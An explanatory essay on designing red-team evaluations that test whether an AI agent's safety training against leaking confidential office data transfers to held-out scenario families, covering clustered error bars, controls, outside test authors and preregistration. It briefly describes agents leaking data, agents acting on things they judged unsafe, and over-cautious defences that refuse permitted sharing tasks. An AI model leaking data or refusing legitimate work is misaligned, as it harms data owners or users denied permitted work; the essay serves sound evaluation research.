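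In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) warns against using the 16 effective runs as a sample size to calculate an exact upper bound on the leak rate, because exact intervals require a whole number of independent trials. If there are no leaks in the 1,000 runs, treating them all as independent gives an upper bound of 0.3%, which is far too optimistic, while using 16 gives 17%. Kaur recommends a model that represents the grouping directly, such as the beta-binomial, in which each family has its own leak rate and those rates follow a beta distribution. With *r* = 0.3, this puts the bound on the average leak rate at about 5%. But five families are too few to check whether the rates follow a beta distribution. Without that assumption, the average could be as high as 45%, since the agent might always leak in the families nobody tested.

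*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups. If all the scores in a group agree perfectly, the group counts as a single observation. With few groups, however, these standard errors tend to understate the uncertainty, and *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), a study of why agents do things they have judged unsafe, includes a split that holds out three of twelve scenario families for testing. The confidence intervals treat each of the 60 scenarios in those three families as a separate observation, so they may be too narrow for a claim about new families.

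At the other extreme, *AGIBenchmark* has one instance per family. This is efficient for estimating an average across families, but *AGIBenchmark* notes that it gives no way to tell whether a task is flawed or unusually hard. The office test's 20 runs per family are a compromise. At *r* = 0.3, its 1,200 runs give about as much information as 180 independent runs, and the 6% leak rate in the last row has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. That is barely enough to support a claim that the leak rate is at most 10%. The small differences between the other rows could be due to chance.

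### Controls that rule out simpler explanations

A low leak rate on new families could have causes other than the agent learning to protect confidential data. Several extra training runs help to check for these. The figures are again invented and refer to the developer's own test with new families and new tools:

| Training | Leak rate | Permitted sharing tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 90% |
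| Ordinary office transcripts from the same generator | 28% | 91% |
| Safety training | 5% | 84% |
| Safety training, plus 10 cases from the test families | 4% | 84% |
| Safety training, plus 100 such cases | 3% | 85% |
| The same amount of safety training, all on the test families | 2% | 88% |

**Benign data.** The data in the second row contains no temptations, so this row shows how much of the fall comes from extra practice at office work, which is 7 of the 30 points. In Mou and colleagues' experiment with new attack wordings, benign data accounted for most of the improvement.

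The last row gives a ceiling, the result for an agent trained on other instances of the test families. This is about the best one could expect from this kind of training, and the main agent's 5% is close to it. If the ceiling had been 20%, a main result of 22% would suggest a hard test or a weak training method rather than poor transfer.

An easier held-out set can also make transfer look better than it is. Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, trained a small Qwen model to cancel planned actions, such as purchase orders, when the evidence or permission for them disappears. One version made the correct decision 92.0% of the time on held-out families, but only 83.8% on fresh cases from the training families. Novelty rarely improves an agent's performance, so the held-out families were probably easier.

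The two rows with added cases form a dose curve, which shows how much a small leak of test material would improve the score. In this example, adding ten cases barely changes the score, so undetected overlap of that size can't explain the result. Akhi's detector, by contrast, gained 30 points of accuracy from 24 examples.

Abouzahra's experiment shows that exposure to the idea behind a test can matter as much as exposure to the test's cases. In one held-out family of cases, an action loses one source of support but has another, so it should go ahead. A model trained on the original data wrongly cancelled 26 of 34 such actions. Versions trained on data that included backup sources of support cancelled none or one. These versions had seen the family's central idea in training, even though the family itself was held out. Each version was trained only once, and the data sets also differed in other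 ways, so the backup sources may not account for the whole change.

The developer trains a simple classifier to predict whether the correct action is to share or to withhold, using only surface features that should not matter, such as the company's name, the list of tools, and the prompt's length and opening words. If the two answers are equally common, the classifier should be right about half the time on the test families. If it is right 90% of the time, the agent could pass without considering who is entitled to the data. Fomin ran a similar check with a classifier that identified a prompt's source. Fomin also tried several standard corrections, including adversarial training and reweighting the examples, but none closed the gap between random splits and whole-dataset splits. A developer who finds such a shortcut should therefore rewrite the cases instead of relying on a correction during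 training.

**Matched harmless tasks.** Each test case needs a harmless twin in which sharing the data is part of the job. If the test case involves sending a salary file to a journalist, the twin could involve sending it to the payroll provider. An agent that refuses everything would fail every twin. Yang and colleagues tested GuardAgent, a defence that writes a program to check an agent's tool calls. With GPT-5.5, it raised the rate of avoiding disguised harm by 0.4 percentage points but cut the completion rate for permitted tasks that sounded risky by 10.5 points. Abouzahra found a similar trade-off. Models trained on the enriched data correctly cancelled 26 to 41 of 55 actions that were no longer authorised, compared with 13 for the original version. However, they correctly kept only 6 to 9 of the 18 actions that were still authorised, compared with 12 for the original. The simplest safeguard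 is to report how often the agent handles both cases in a pair correctly.

### Outside authors and advance registration

The developer's own test families may reflect the same assumptions as the training data even when no case appears in both. The final test should therefore come from people who have not seen the training data, the templates or the developer's earlier tests. These people need to know the claim being tested and the definition of a leak, and they need a working set of tools. The developer should receive only one overall result, and if it uses that result to change the training, the next test needs new families. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep such test sets under controlled access.

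Outside authors also have to show that their test can catch an unsafe agent. They can run it on a model known to leak, which Kaur calls a positive control, and on one known to be careful. Suppose a testing campaign finds a leak in 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, even five independent clean campaigns multiply the odds by less than eight. Kaur also counts a campaign as one trial if each attempt builds on the last, even if an expert sends a hundred messages.

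Registering the plan in advance makes it harder to adjust the test until it gives the desired answer. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated a test of whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just been shown, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and outlier treatment. Depending on the combination, the results showed a strong effect, no effect or the reverse effect. Researchers can easily run another combination, and they need not report in a published paper how many they tried.

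Under Vaccaro's template, researchers report exact model versions, the full text of the prompts, the judge and its instructions, rules for excluding failed runs, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. For a transfer claim, the developer should also state which families are for training and which are for testing, how each factor is divided, and what result would refute the claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, similarly requires developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. It gives full credit only if they say whether they registered this beforehand.

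A developer can register a test and still keep it secret by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the test files. Anyone who later sees the files can recompute the hash and check that nobody has changed them.

Interest in registration is growing, but few developers seem to practise it. Carro, Burnell and colleagues have proposed a protocol for AI evaluations in *PREP-Eval*, and NIST, the US standards institute, has drafted voluntary guidance on defining, running and reporting automated benchmark tests. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* says that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found registration details for none of 635 benchmarks. The PRML proposal's author developed a registration format, and so has an interest in showing that registration is rare.

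Registration also does not guarantee that a test measures what the researchers intend, as *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* points out. A developer could register five near copies of the training families as test families, follow the plan perfectly, and still not show transfer.

### Is the full design worth the trouble?

The most obvious objection is cost. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developers of one coding agent capped each task at $4 in 2024, so a single pass through a benchmark of about 2,000 tasks could cost over $8,000. The office design has five tests of 1,200 runs. Running every test and its harmless twin before and after safety training takes 24,000 runs, or up to $96,000 at $4 each. Training the control agents separately would add to the cost.

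A developer with less money can begin with the outside authors' test and its twins, which take 4,800 runs and cost up to $19,200. If the result is disappointing, the developer can add the single-factor tests to find out why. Reducing the number of runs per family saves money and lowers precision only slightly, but reducing the number of families lowers it more. A developer who can afford only five families can still publish the result with a narrower claim.

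The second objection is that scenario families have no natural boundaries. One person might count leaks to a journalist and leaks to a competitor as two families, and another might count them as one. If 60 clean families are really 20 groups of three, the upper bound on the share of failing families rises from 5% to 14%. The developer can ask two people to group the cases independently, then report the bound for both a fine and a coarse grouping.

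Methods that measure differences between individual cases do not need fixed families, but they still depend on researchers' judgement about which differences matter. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends compound-based splits to questions that were not generated by a grammar, but researchers still have to decide what counts as an atom. Joeres and colleagues' method needs a measure of similarity. For agents, this measure should compare recorded plots (who is tempted, by what, and what would count as failure) rather than the wording of prompts.

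The strongest safety objection to holding out families is that training on them could have made the agent safer, especially if, say, 60 of them reveal dangerous behaviour. One solution is for the developer to train several agents, leaving out a different group of families each time, and test each agent on the group it missed. The developer then trains the agent for release on all the families. This rotation estimates how well the training method transfers, while the test written by outside authors is used to check the released agent itself.

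Holding families back may also weaken training less than expected. Training on Kutasov and colleagues' advice chats worked about as well on the honeypots as training on a far larger set of near copies, so the amount of data was not the main limit there. For a narrow, severe risk, the developer can still train on every known case and limit the claim accordingly.

### A reporting checklist

A report of a transfer claim should state:

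- the claim, with its threshold and the situations it excludes;
- the values of each factor in training and in the test, and which factors are held out singly and jointly;
- how the developer defined families and grouped close relatives;
- the number of families, the runs in each, the correlation within families and an interval that allows for it;
- results before and after safety training for each family, including the worst;
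- results for the harmless twins and for the other controls;
- who wrote the final test, what they had seen, and how often it caught an agent known to be unsafe;
- what the developer registered in advance, any departures from the plan, and how many times anyone used the test before.
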